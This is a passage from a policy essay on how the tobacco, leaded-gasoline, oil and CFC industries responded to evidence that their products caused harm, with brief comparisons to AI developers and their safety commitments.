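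The payments rose and fell with sales, and the leading companies promptly raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid most of the cost. State laws also made companies outside the agreement set money aside, so that they could not undercut the signatories. No signatory had to fear that paying would lose it customers.

### Smokers, governments and firms

Smokers responded to the evidence first, though unevenly. Americans bought fewer cigarettes in 1953 and 1954, but purchases then rose again until 1963. The share of adults who smoked fell from about 43% in 1965 to about 18% half a century after the Surgeon General's report. Taxes, smoking bans and help with quitting also contributed to that decline.

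Governments took 14 years from the first major studies to reach an official verdict, 21 to ban cigarette advertising from television and radio, and 59 to give a regulator real power over the product. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 let the Food and Drug Administration regulate what goes into cigarettes but not ban them outright. Philip Morris supported the act, but its rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on marketing would help the company that already led the market.

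Under pressure from the courts, the large firms changed what they said in public in the late 1990s, but they kept selling cigarettes. The government asked for as much as $130 billion to help smokers quit, then cut its request to $14.5 billion before Judge Kessler ruled. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, but did not order a programme to help smokers quit. Even the courts moved slowly, and the corrections first appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, after years of appeals, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

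### How AI differs

Reports on AI policy cite tobacco as a precedent, but the leaders of several AI developers have themselves warned of catastrophe, so they could hardly campaign now by claiming that nobody has proved any danger. The worst harm from AI would also reach their own staff and families, whereas tobacco executives could profit from cigarettes without smoking them. This shared exposure may be less of a safeguard than it seems, since many people in the tobacco industry did smoke.

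A developer can still accept that AI is dangerous in general while disputing each finding about its own systems. It can also offer voluntary rules in place of laws. The tobacco case is also a reason to be wary of cooperation between developers. Developers who wanted to pause together would have to talk to their competitors, as the cigarette makers did at the Plaza, and outsiders would need to see what they had agreed.

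### The six questions answered

1. What did people know, and who knew it? Researchers had strong evidence by 1950 and a supporting animal experiment by 1953. The companies' internal documents recognised the link before 1964.
2. How legible was the evidence? Anyone could follow the main numbers, but the method was unfamiliar, the disease took decades to appear, and most doctors smoked.
3. Who bore the harm? Mainly customers, who were addicted, and the people around them. Public health programmes paid part of the cost.
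4. What would it have cost a firm to act alone? A firm that stopped selling would have lost its business to the others. One that admitted the danger, or sold a safer brand, would have invited lawsuits over everything it had already sold.
5. What did the firms do? They denied the link together, paid for research that kept the question open, and sold filters.
6. What finally changed their conduct, and after how long? Lawsuits by the states, Liggett's defection and the 1998 settlement, nearly half a century after the studies of 1950.

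## Leaded gasoline: fifty years from the first deaths to the phase-down

Unlike cigarette makers, who kept selling while scientists studied the danger, the makers of leaded gasoline suspended sales in May 1925, after several workers had died making the additive. Production did not restart for more than nine months. But they resumed before anyone knew whether breathing leaded exhaust for years was safe, and the American government did not start phasing out lead for another half-century.

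### Why the companies chose lead

A gasoline engine gets more work from each gallon the harder it compresses the mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. But at high compression, ordinary gasoline tends to knock, burning so suddenly that it makes a hammering noise and can damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon stopped the knock.

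GM was trying to overtake Ford by selling more powerful and stylish cars. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes better fuel as central to that plan. The additive, tetraethyl lead, was also a business in itself. Treating a gallon cost about a penny, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could make 3 cents a gallon on a fifth of the market, or about $36 million a year. GM held the patent on using tetraethyl lead in fuel, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held one on manufacturing it. In August 1924 the two companies formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation.

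DuPont, which owned part of GM, made the additive. In a 1923 letter, Irénée du Pont wanted the work treated like a war order because "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition" (Kovarik, 2005, *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*).

Lead competed with other ways to stop knock. Gasoline with 10 to 20% ethanol worked just as well, and about two dozen other countries used such blends. American companies were already selling gasoline mixed with benzene. Midgley called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. Ford reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce, so the alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost 1 to 4 cents, and it would have replaced some of the gasoline.

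Supplying enough ethanol would have been harder. Midgley's profit estimate implies a national market of about 6 billion gallons a year, so even a 10% blend sold everywhere would have needed 600 million gallons of alcohol. But ethanol didn't have to replace lead everywhere at once, because the country had barely started using lead. The main drawback of ethanol for GM was probably that anyone could sell it.

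### The deaths at Bayway

Scientists warned the companies before the first sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. The Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, and Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, though no one had collected experimental data.

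The health service decided not to run its own study, partly because it might take a year. GM instead paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust. By August 1924 the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve the results before publication.

Workers were already dying at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's at Deepwater, New Jersey, but few outsiders connected the deaths. Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five men died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery near Elizabeth, New Jersey, where workers had been calling the product "loony gas". Rosner and Markowitz report that another 35 of the 49 men in the lead unit became seriously ill. Some hallucinated insects and snatched at them, and hospital staff put several in straitjackets.

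Midgley had taken a long holiday in Florida about a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning. On 30 October he met the press, washed his hands in tetraethyl lead and blamed careless workers. The next day the Bureau of Mines published a preliminary report that called a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and a leading authority on lead, objected that the bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and let no lead dust accumulate. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline.

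The deaths were clearly not a statistical accident, but they were evidence only about the concentrated additive. Drivers bought it mixed with more than a thousand parts of gasoline, so the companies could accept that the factories were dangerous, promise to improve them, and still maintain that the fuel was safe for the public.

### The pause of 1925

Ethyl stopped distributing the additive on 5 May 1925, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Filling stations had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline by then. The suspension was voluntary, and patents prevented rivals from selling the same additive while it lasted. The AI developers who paused training in 2026 did not have this protection from competitors.

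On 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference of more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records his opening remarks. He said that no federal law let him restrict the additive even if it proved harmful, but that he had received assurances that "no police measures will be necessary" in that case. This was close to an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if stated evidence appears, but Cumming did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

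Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that the country could not give up over a possible hazard. Midgley had told chemists the month before that no other known material could do the same. The organisers had planned to hear from people with other anti-knock fuels, but dropped that part at the last minute. Four months later Howard wrote privately to GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, that benzene blends were "equal or superior" to leaded gasoline at preventing knock.

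Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, was the strongest critic. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel before the public and the government noticed. He wanted the companies to prove the fuel harmless before they sold it. Hamilton pointed out that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not in the whole country. Most of the public health officials thought it unfair to ban the fuel without proof of harm.

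### A seven-month answer

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, paid for entirely with public money, to report by 1 January if possible. That left too little time to observe new exposures for long, so the committee chose to study men in Ohio, where some businesses had used leaded gasoline for about two years and still had supplies.

| Group | Men | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers using unleaded gasoline |
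| B | 77 | Drivers using leaded gasoline |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded gasoline |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded gasoline |
| E | 61 | Factory workers exposed to lead dust |

Except for the doctor who took job histories, the examiners did not know which group each man belonged to. They found clear signs of lead poisoning in some of the factory workers but none in groups B and D. The two groups of drivers had practically the same amount of lead in their stools.

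Even so, the study could easily have missed a serious problem. If one man in a hundred had developed obvious lead poisoning within two years, the chance of finding no cases among the 134 men in groups B and D would have been 0.99¹³⁴, or about 26%. The committee examined no women or children and could not observe the effects of twenty years of exposure. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe, it relied on a test in Ethyl's laboratory, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik points out that a short test mostly measures lead building up in a new engine, which can't go on storing it indefinitely.

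In January 1926 the committee found "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. It also warned that wider use or longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. A second conference adopted the report unanimously. By September, Standard Oil filling stations had signs announcing that Ethyl was back, according to *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926), a sarcastic article in the communist *Daily Worker*.

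The pause ended because everyone treated the committee's report as the point at which it should end. A seven-month study that found no proof of danger was enough for the companies to resume sales, and they did not have to show that decades of exposure were safe. Once sales resumed, the government had no power to stop them nationally, and the further research the committee wanted was never publicly funded.

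### Kehoe's burden of proof

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, took over the research. He also ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. He argued that the industry should pay for the remaining studies because the committee had found no immediate danger. His general position, which later writers named the Kehoe rule, was that leaded gasoline should be presumed safe until someone demonstrated actual harm.

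Kehoe supported this with four claims:

- People naturally absorb lead.
- The body has ways of coping with it.
- It is harmless below a certain threshold.
- The public's exposure is far below that threshold.

He tested the threshold by having volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years. For adults he settled on 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, the level at which a doctor would notice symptoms. This threshold did not account for subtler damage or for damage to growing children.

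Asking critics to prove harm can be reasonable, but only if someone independent is looking for it. The case for it is that nobody can prove a product will never hurt anyone, and a society that insisted on such proof would ban many useful things. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, made this argument in a private letter, although he agreed that it would be wholesome to keep lead out of people's bodies. He also wrote an unsigned journal editorial that reported the fuel's "complete safety". For about forty years, most of the research came from Kehoe's group and others the industry paid, so the lack of damaging results was weak evidence of safety.

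Independent researchers could face pressure from the lead industry. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, the industry offered to fund Byers's research and threatened to sue him when he refused, and the work stopped. The lead industry faced very little independent research until the 1960s, whereas the tobacco companies had to cast doubt on a large body of it.

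### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, and his samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and even his own hair. He built an unusually clean laboratory to keep it out. There he found that earlier scientists had mistaken contamination for the natural level of lead.

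In 1965 Patterson estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times as much lead as it naturally would. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a 2025 review, supports his estimate, giving a range of 100 to 2,600 times for the peak years of leaded gasoline. Patterson's finding undermined Kehoe's first claim. If nearly everyone Kehoe had called normal was already contaminated, comparing people with one another could not show what lead did to them.

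Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing the paper so that others could demolish it. The two men gave opposing testimony to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding. He also nearly lost his job, because oil industry employees on the institute's board of visitors pressed his dean to dismiss him. He used other funding to measure lead in layers of Arctic ice, which confirmed the rise.

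Patterson had shown that people were heavily exposed to lead, but he had not measured any harm to them. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman looked for harm in children, and measured their exposure from their baby teeth because teeth retain lead after it has left the blood. In a 1979 study, he and his colleagues gave psychological tests to 58 children with high tooth lead levels and 100 with low levels. The high-lead children scored about 4.5 IQ points lower on average, and none of 39 other variables the team checked explained the difference. Teachers also rated 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels, and they reported more classroom problems as lead increased.

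Losing a few IQ points hardly matters for one child, but a drop of that size in a country's average matters a great deal. If the average fell from 100 to 95.5 with the usual spread, the share of people scoring below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 4.5%. The study could not show how much of the lead came from gasoline, since children also swallowed lead from old paint.

A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but scientific advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the accusation. In 1991 Needleman faced a National Institutes of Health inquiry, which Kovarik traces to a law firm representing Ethyl. That inquiry also upheld his methods and conclusions.

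### Why car makers turned against lead

Needleman's study came too late to explain why firms began to abandon leaded gasoline. That process started with the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90% cut in new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, but not of lead.

GM thought the best way to comply was a catalytic converter, an exhaust device that uses metals such as platinum to turn pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so GM, which had introduced leaded gasoline, now needed filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, after several years of work on converters, so it no longer lost money if drivers stopped buying the lead additive.

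The law also applied to all car makers, so none could gain an advantage by keeping engines that needed lead. In January 1973 the EPA required filling stations to offer some lead-free gasoline, and converters appeared on most new cars from the 1975 model year. Neither step required a car company to accept that lead was harming children.

### The court changes the burden of proof

Converters didn't affect cars already on the road, and in 1976 about 90% of American gasoline still contained lead. The EPA was separately trying to reduce lead for health reasons. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how hard it was to find scientists who would publicly support the agency's first proposal, in February 1972. The EPA issued its final rule in November 1973, after a court ordered it to decide within 30 days. The rule required refiners to cut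 the average lead content of all the gasoline they made from about 2.2 grams per gallon in 1973 to 0.5 grams over five years.

Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued, arguing that the law required proof that lead from gasoline, by itself, had caused actual harm. Such proof would have been extremely difficult to obtain, because lead from exhaust, paint and food is the same once it reaches the blood. A three-judge panel sided with the companies, two to one. Its opinion, summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), required proof that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a large part of the population.

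In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit voted five to four, on the same evidence, to reverse a panel decision that had voided the EPA's rule. Congress had allowed the agency to regulate a fuel additive that "will endanger" public health, and Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a person can be in danger without ever being hurt. The EPA could therefore act on a significant risk and count gasoline's contribution on top of the lead people got elsewhere. It still needed a rational basis in the evidence, but it no longer had to wait for the proof required under Kehoe's rule.

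### From the phase-down to 2021

A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. The decline roughly matched the fall in lead sold in gasoline. Other sources of lead were also declining, but the match was close enough to make it very hard to defend the companies' old claim that exhaust added little to what people absorbed from other sources. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits on lead in gasoline, but it ended up tightening them.

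From 1982 the EPA also let refiners trade lead allowances. A refiner that made 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline with 0.8 grams of lead per gallon, when the limit was 1.1, could sell the unused 3 million grams to a refiner that was not ready to meet the limit. Refiners could now make money from competitors by cutting lead early, which would otherwise have given those competitors an advantage. The EPA lowered the limit for leaded gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986, and the trading scheme ended the following year.

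The average blood lead level of children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, the year the United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a later review, states that no level of lead is safe.

Makers of lead additives resisted to the end, sometimes by arguing that unleaded fuel was a danger to public health. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how one of them, Octel, warned New Zealanders in newspaper advertisements in the 1990s that high-octane unleaded fuel would cause cancer because its exhaust contained more benzene. Some replacements for lead did cause harm. American refiners turned to a compound called MTBE, which by the end of the 1990s had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater (McGarity, *MTBE*, 2019). Algeria, the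 last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small aircraft still use it.

### The six questions answered

1. What did people know, and who knew it? The companies and federal health officials had warnings by 1922, and the newspapers reported the workers' deaths in 1924. Strong evidence of harm to children at everyday levels came in the 1970s.
2. How legible was the evidence? Anyone could understand the deaths at Bayway. The slower harm needed special measurements, and scientists paid by the industry did most of the measuring until the 1960s.
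3. Who bore the harm? Workers first, then everyone who lived near traffic, especially children, who bought no gasoline.
4. What would it have cost a firm to act alone? GM and Standard Oil would have given up a very profitable patented product. A refiner that dropped lead would have had to sell fuel that knocked or pay more for another remedy.
5. What did the firms do? They suspended sales for a study, resumed when it found no proof of danger, paid for most of the later research and fought regulation in court.
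6. What finally changed their conduct, and after how long? A law about other pollutants turned the car makers against lead in the 1970s, about fifty years after the first deaths. Limits based on health evidence then forced refiners to remove nearly all of it by 1986.

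## Oil companies and climate change

Exxon, the largest American oil company, paid for research into the harm its product might do, and its scientists found the danger and told management. The lead industry also paid for research, but its scientists spent about forty years finding little wrong with leaded gasoline. AI developers are in a position similar to Exxon's, because their own researchers produce much of the evidence that AI systems misbehave. It is harder for executives to dismiss scientists their company hired as hostile or badly informed than to dismiss outside critics that way.

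### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In July 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black warned the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. It found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003 in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications. Twelve came from models that company scientists built or ran, usually with academics. The other four came from outside research that Exxon's scientists had passed on.

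The researchers compared each projection with later observations in two ways: by warming per decade, and by warming relative to the extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases. With the second measure, a good climate model would not fail because someone had guessed future emissions wrongly. A projection passed if the difference between forecast and observation was within the margin of error. Some graphs showed several emissions scenarios, so the researchers also tallied the results with each graph or table counted once.

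| What they counted | Passed on warming per decade | Passed after allowing for emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 separate projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Eighteen academic and government projections from roughly the same period averaged 0.19°C.

A vague forecast can pass this kind of test more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error of assuming no warming. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a model had predicted 0.15°C, the model's error would be a quarter of the no-warming error, and its score would be 75%. The company's own models averaged 72% on warming per decade. The predictions that NASA's James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

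Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their oil shares. But the documents are public, so anyone who distrusts the results can repeat the calculations.

### What Exxon told everyone else

A 1988 Exxon memo set out a public position that would "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models were not good enough to show how a carbon dioxide level of 600 parts per million would differ from 450. An Exxon projection from 1982 implies 1.3°C more warming at the higher level.

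Exxon, which became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999, rejected the 2023 study. A spokesman said that people who talk about how "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and the company has accused critics of presenting honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. In 2019, a New York judge ruled that the state had not proved the company misled investors. That case was about how the company accounted for the future costs of climate regulation, so it did not settle whether Exxon had misled the public about the science.

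Some evidence supports the claim of honest debate. Andy May's *The Exxon Climate Papers* (2016), a blog post by a climate sceptic, quotes Duane Levine, an Exxon manager who wrote in 1989 that he did not believe science had demonstrated man-made warming. This fits the company's forecasts, since its scientists had estimated that the warming would first be detectable around 2000. The same reasoning can't excuse a 2004 company statement that uncertainty still prevented objective conclusions about the human role. Exxon also published some of its research in journals, so it can fairly say that it didn't hide the science from other scientists, but its public statements still contradicted that science.

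The researchers had little control over what Exxon did with their work. In 1982, Exxon cut that year's carbon dioxide research budget from $900,000 to $385,000 and planned only $150,000 for 1983, according to a 1982 memo summarised by Climate Files, an archive of industry documents. Oil prices were falling, so this may have been ordinary cost-cutting. The company's scientists kept publishing on climate for decades, but Exxon did not base its business plans or public statements on their findings.

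### A coalition that lost the scientific argument

In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) to resist compulsory cuts in carbon emissions. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traces its history from tax filings, testimony to Congress and internal papers. Chemical companies had recently had to accept compulsory cuts under the ozone treaty, and the GCC's founders wanted to prevent the same outcome for carbon.

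The GCC grew from 16 members to 79 in two years. Electricity, coal, steel and rail companies and their trade associations made up about 45% of the membership on average. Oil and gas made up about 15%, although the American Petroleum Institute (API) represented all the major oil companies. The GCC told Congress that the science was uncertain, that cuts would hurt the economy, and that the United States should not act alone.

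The Global Climate Coalition's (GCC) own scientific advisers undermined the first argument. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist, drafted a primer for members. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* recounts that he called the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions well established and wrote that it "cannot be denied". He also rebutted the main sceptical theories. The GCC removed the rebuttal before publishing the primer, and in the same month its bulletin cited two of the scientists whose arguments Bernstein had found unconvincing.

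That month the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, concluded that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate. The GCC joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, accusing him of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman defended him. Governments still endorsed the assessment in July 1996, and one IPCC official called the attack "totally ineffective".

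The GCC had more success with arguments about cost and fairness. In July 1997 it helped win support for a Senate resolution against any climate treaty that seriously harmed the American economy or didn't require developing countries to cut emissions too. The resolution passed 95–0. An allied campaign then spent $13 million on the theme "It's not global and it won't work". That December the Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which required cuts only from developed countries. It signed the treaty in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate for approval. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2001. Talking points for a meeting with the GCC that year credited the group with influencing his decision.

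Some in the industry were unhappy about relying on economics. In April 1998 Joe Walker of the API circulated a draft plan that people from Exxon, Chevron, a large electricity company and several conservative groups had helped to write. Walker (1998), in *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, complained that industry had "ceded the science", which made opposition to Kyoto look selfish. He wanted to reopen the scientific question, and wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". The proposals included:

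- recruiting five scientists who were new to the debate and training them to speak to the media
- a $5 million centre to supply Congress and journalists with an alternative to the IPCC
- teaching materials for schools

The plan, which leaked that month, was a draft still seeking funding, so it is better evidence of what the participants wanted than of what the companies later did. One of its aims was to make the industry's own senior leaders more aware of the uncertainties. A campaign to spread doubt can therefore affect people inside the companies as well as the public, and executives may come to believe arguments they hear often enough.

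### BP leaves, and later retreats

BP was the first major oil company to leave the GCC. Brulle dates its departure to October 1996, but other accounts often give 1997, when BP's chief executive, John Browne, called for action on climate change in a speech at Stanford. Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019) quotes BP's explanation that companies should consider climate policy once the danger "cannot be discounted", without waiting for conclusive proof. The lead industry had done nearly the opposite under the Kehoe rule, waiting for proof of harm.

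Eight other companies, including four more oil companies and two carmakers, left the coalition by 2000. Shareholders and campaigners had pressed them to go, and they had little to lose by leaving. After 1997, many American firms believed the Senate would never approve the Kyoto Protocol, so they had less need for a coalition to fight it.

BP also changed its operations. In 1998 Browne promised that BP would cut its own greenhouse gas emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. BP reached the target about eight years early and said it had saved money, partly by wasting less gas. But the target did not cover the much larger emissions from customers burning BP's fuel. BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" in 2000 and expanded its solar and wind businesses. It closed the solar business in 2011 after cheaper Chinese panels made it unprofitable.

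BP made a more expensive commitment in 2020, when it said it would reduce oil and gas production by 40% by 2030 and invest ten times as much in low-carbon energy. In 2023 it lowered the planned production cut to 25%. In February 2025 it abandoned the cut, raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and reduced planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year. Shell also weakened its climate targets in 2024.

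Competition was part of the reason. ExxonMobil and Chevron had stayed with oil and gas, and their shares had done much better than BP's. Elliott Management, an investment firm known for forcing changes at companies, bought a large stake in BP and pressed it to cut spending and raise profits. BP's production cut would also have done little for the climate by itself. It amounted to about a million barrels a day of oil and gas combined, when the world was using about 100 million barrels a day of oil alone, and rivals could have replaced much of it. The cut would have cost shareholders money while barely reducing the danger, much like a pause by one firm in the simple race model when its rival carries on.

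BP had other reasons to retreat, though. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made oil and gas more profitable, while rising interest rates and construction costs hurt wind power. Even a company with no competitors would have been tempted to move money back into oil and gas. BP's chief executive at the time, Murray Auchincloss, said that it had gone "too far, too fast" and had been too optimistic about how quickly the world would give up fossil fuels. None of this made climate change look less dangerous. Competitive pressure probably made the retreat faster and deeper, but it wasn't the only cause. A rule limiting every producer would have removed much of BP's disadvantage, and might have raised the price of the oil it still sold.

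### The endangerment finding

Governments can make every company pay, so they may be a better audience for the evidence if companies can't bear the cost of acting alone. On climate change, however, governments accepted the evidence and still did little about it for years. The US Senate approved the first United Nations climate treaty in 1992, after American negotiators had made sure it contained no binding emissions cuts.

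In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, the law the EPA had used against lead. The agency then had to decide whether they endangered the public, and in December 2009, 21 years after Hansen's testimony, it issued an endangerment finding for six of them. The law covers pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, so the EPA did not have to prove that the gases had already hurt anyone. Congress adopted that wording in 1977 after the court battle over leaded gasoline.

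A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012, and the EPA used it as the basis for limits on emissions from vehicles, power plants, and oil and gas operations. In March 2025 the Trump administration began to reconsider the finding. The first proposal challenged the science, relying partly on a report by five authors. *Trump repeals EPA's ability to regulate climate pollution* (Nilsen, 2026) calls them climate contrarians.

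The final rule, announced on 12 February 2026, repealed the finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, mostly on other grounds. According to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), the EPA's two main arguments were that the law did not let it regulate vehicles to address global climate change, and that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate through 2100. The agency did not rely on any new findings about climate change, according to Mondaq's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The EPA left its rules on power plants for later.

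Under the second ground, almost any emitter could avoid cuts, because most individual sources of emissions are small compared with the world total. In the leaded gasoline case, the court had let the EPA count gasoline's contribution on top of the lead people absorbed from elsewhere.

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the repeal on 18 February. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* reports that 24 states and a number of cities and counties followed in March. On 22 April, the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). One motion asked the court to suspend the repeal. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) reports that, as of 15 August, preliminary motions were still undecided and the court had set no timetable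 for the main arguments. Both accounts come from opponents of the finding, who are impatient for a ruling. Menton suspects the judges of stalling until a Democratic president could reverse the repeal in 2029.

The companies may not benefit as much as they expect. Grist's *Trump Just Killed the EPA's Ability to Fight Climate Change* explains that if federal law no longer covers greenhouse gases, states may be free to write their own rules, and people harmed by climate change may find it easier to sue.

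### Why accepting the evidence was not enough

Only a few companies made lead additives, and refiners had other ways to stop engines knocking, but almost every industry used fossil fuels. The members of the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) included railways, carmakers, steelmakers, chemical companies and electricity suppliers, so a politician who voted for emissions cuts would upset employers nearly everywhere. The GCC paid for studies that made the cost of those cuts look as large as possible. One of them, in 1998, put the direct cost of the Kyoto Protocol at $2,700 for a family of four. An economist who worked on several of the studies later said that the cost of doing nothing had deliberately not been fully examined.

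The costs also come long before most of the benefits. At an interest rate of 5%, preventing $100 of damage in fifty years is worth about $9 today. At 2% it is worth about $37, so the value of acting now depends heavily on how much weight a government gives to people who are too young to vote or not yet born.

Each country also fears acting alone. Suppose ten equal countries can each cut a tonne of emissions for $50, and each tonne cut prevents $200 of damage that they would have shared equally. A country that acts alone spends $50 to save itself $20. If all ten act, each spends $50 and saves $200. Evidence that the damage was twice as bad would raise the benefit of acting alone to $40, which is still less than the cost. Governments are therefore in much the same position as competing companies, with no world government to bind them all.

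The GCC used this fear by insisting on cuts by developing countries at a time when, as Brulle notes, those countries would not agree to them. But the fear would have existed without the GCC, and it did not depend on doubts about the science.

Accepting the evidence did have some effect. The vehicle standards applied to cars from the 2012 model year onwards and survived three changes of president before the repeal. But the United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A company deciding whether to build a factory that will run for thirty years can't rely on a rule that may disappear after the next election.

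### The six questions answered

1. What did people know, and who knew it? Exxon's managers had warnings from their own scientists by 1977, and academic and government researchers knew about as much. Governments endorsed the conclusion that humans were influencing the climate in 1996.
2. How legible was the evidence? Experts could check it, and the IPCC summarised it for governments. The public had to trust forecasts of gradual change, which left room for a doubt campaign.
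3. Who bore the harm? People everywhere, most of them in the future, including many who had burned little fuel.
4. What would it have cost a firm to act alone? Saving energy could pay for itself. Producing less oil meant giving up sales and investors to rivals, with little benefit to the climate.
5. What did the firms do? Exxon stressed uncertainty in public, and many companies joined the GCC to fight binding cuts. BP left early and invested in low-carbon energy, but later returned to oil and gas.
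6. What finally changed their conduct, and after how long? Open denial became less common, but nearly fifty years after Black's briefing the major companies are still investing heavily in oil and gas, and the United States has repealed its main legal basis for limiting the emissions.

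## CFCs: DuPont's promise to stop if the evidence was good enough

In 1975 DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), publicly promised to stop making them if good evidence showed they were dangerous. Thirteen years later it announced it would stop. No cigarette, lead or oil company in the earlier cases gave up a major product on such terms, so this is the best historical support for hoping that evidence can move a leading firm. But by the time DuPont acted, a treaty already limited its rivals, CFCs earned it very little, and it had another product to sell.

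### How CFCs destroy ozone

A General Motors team led by Thomas Midgley developed CFCs in the 1920s. They were cheap, did not burn and were not poisonous. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history based partly on help from DuPont officials.

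In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down or washes them out, so they slowly drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The stratosphere also holds most of the world's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

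The chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

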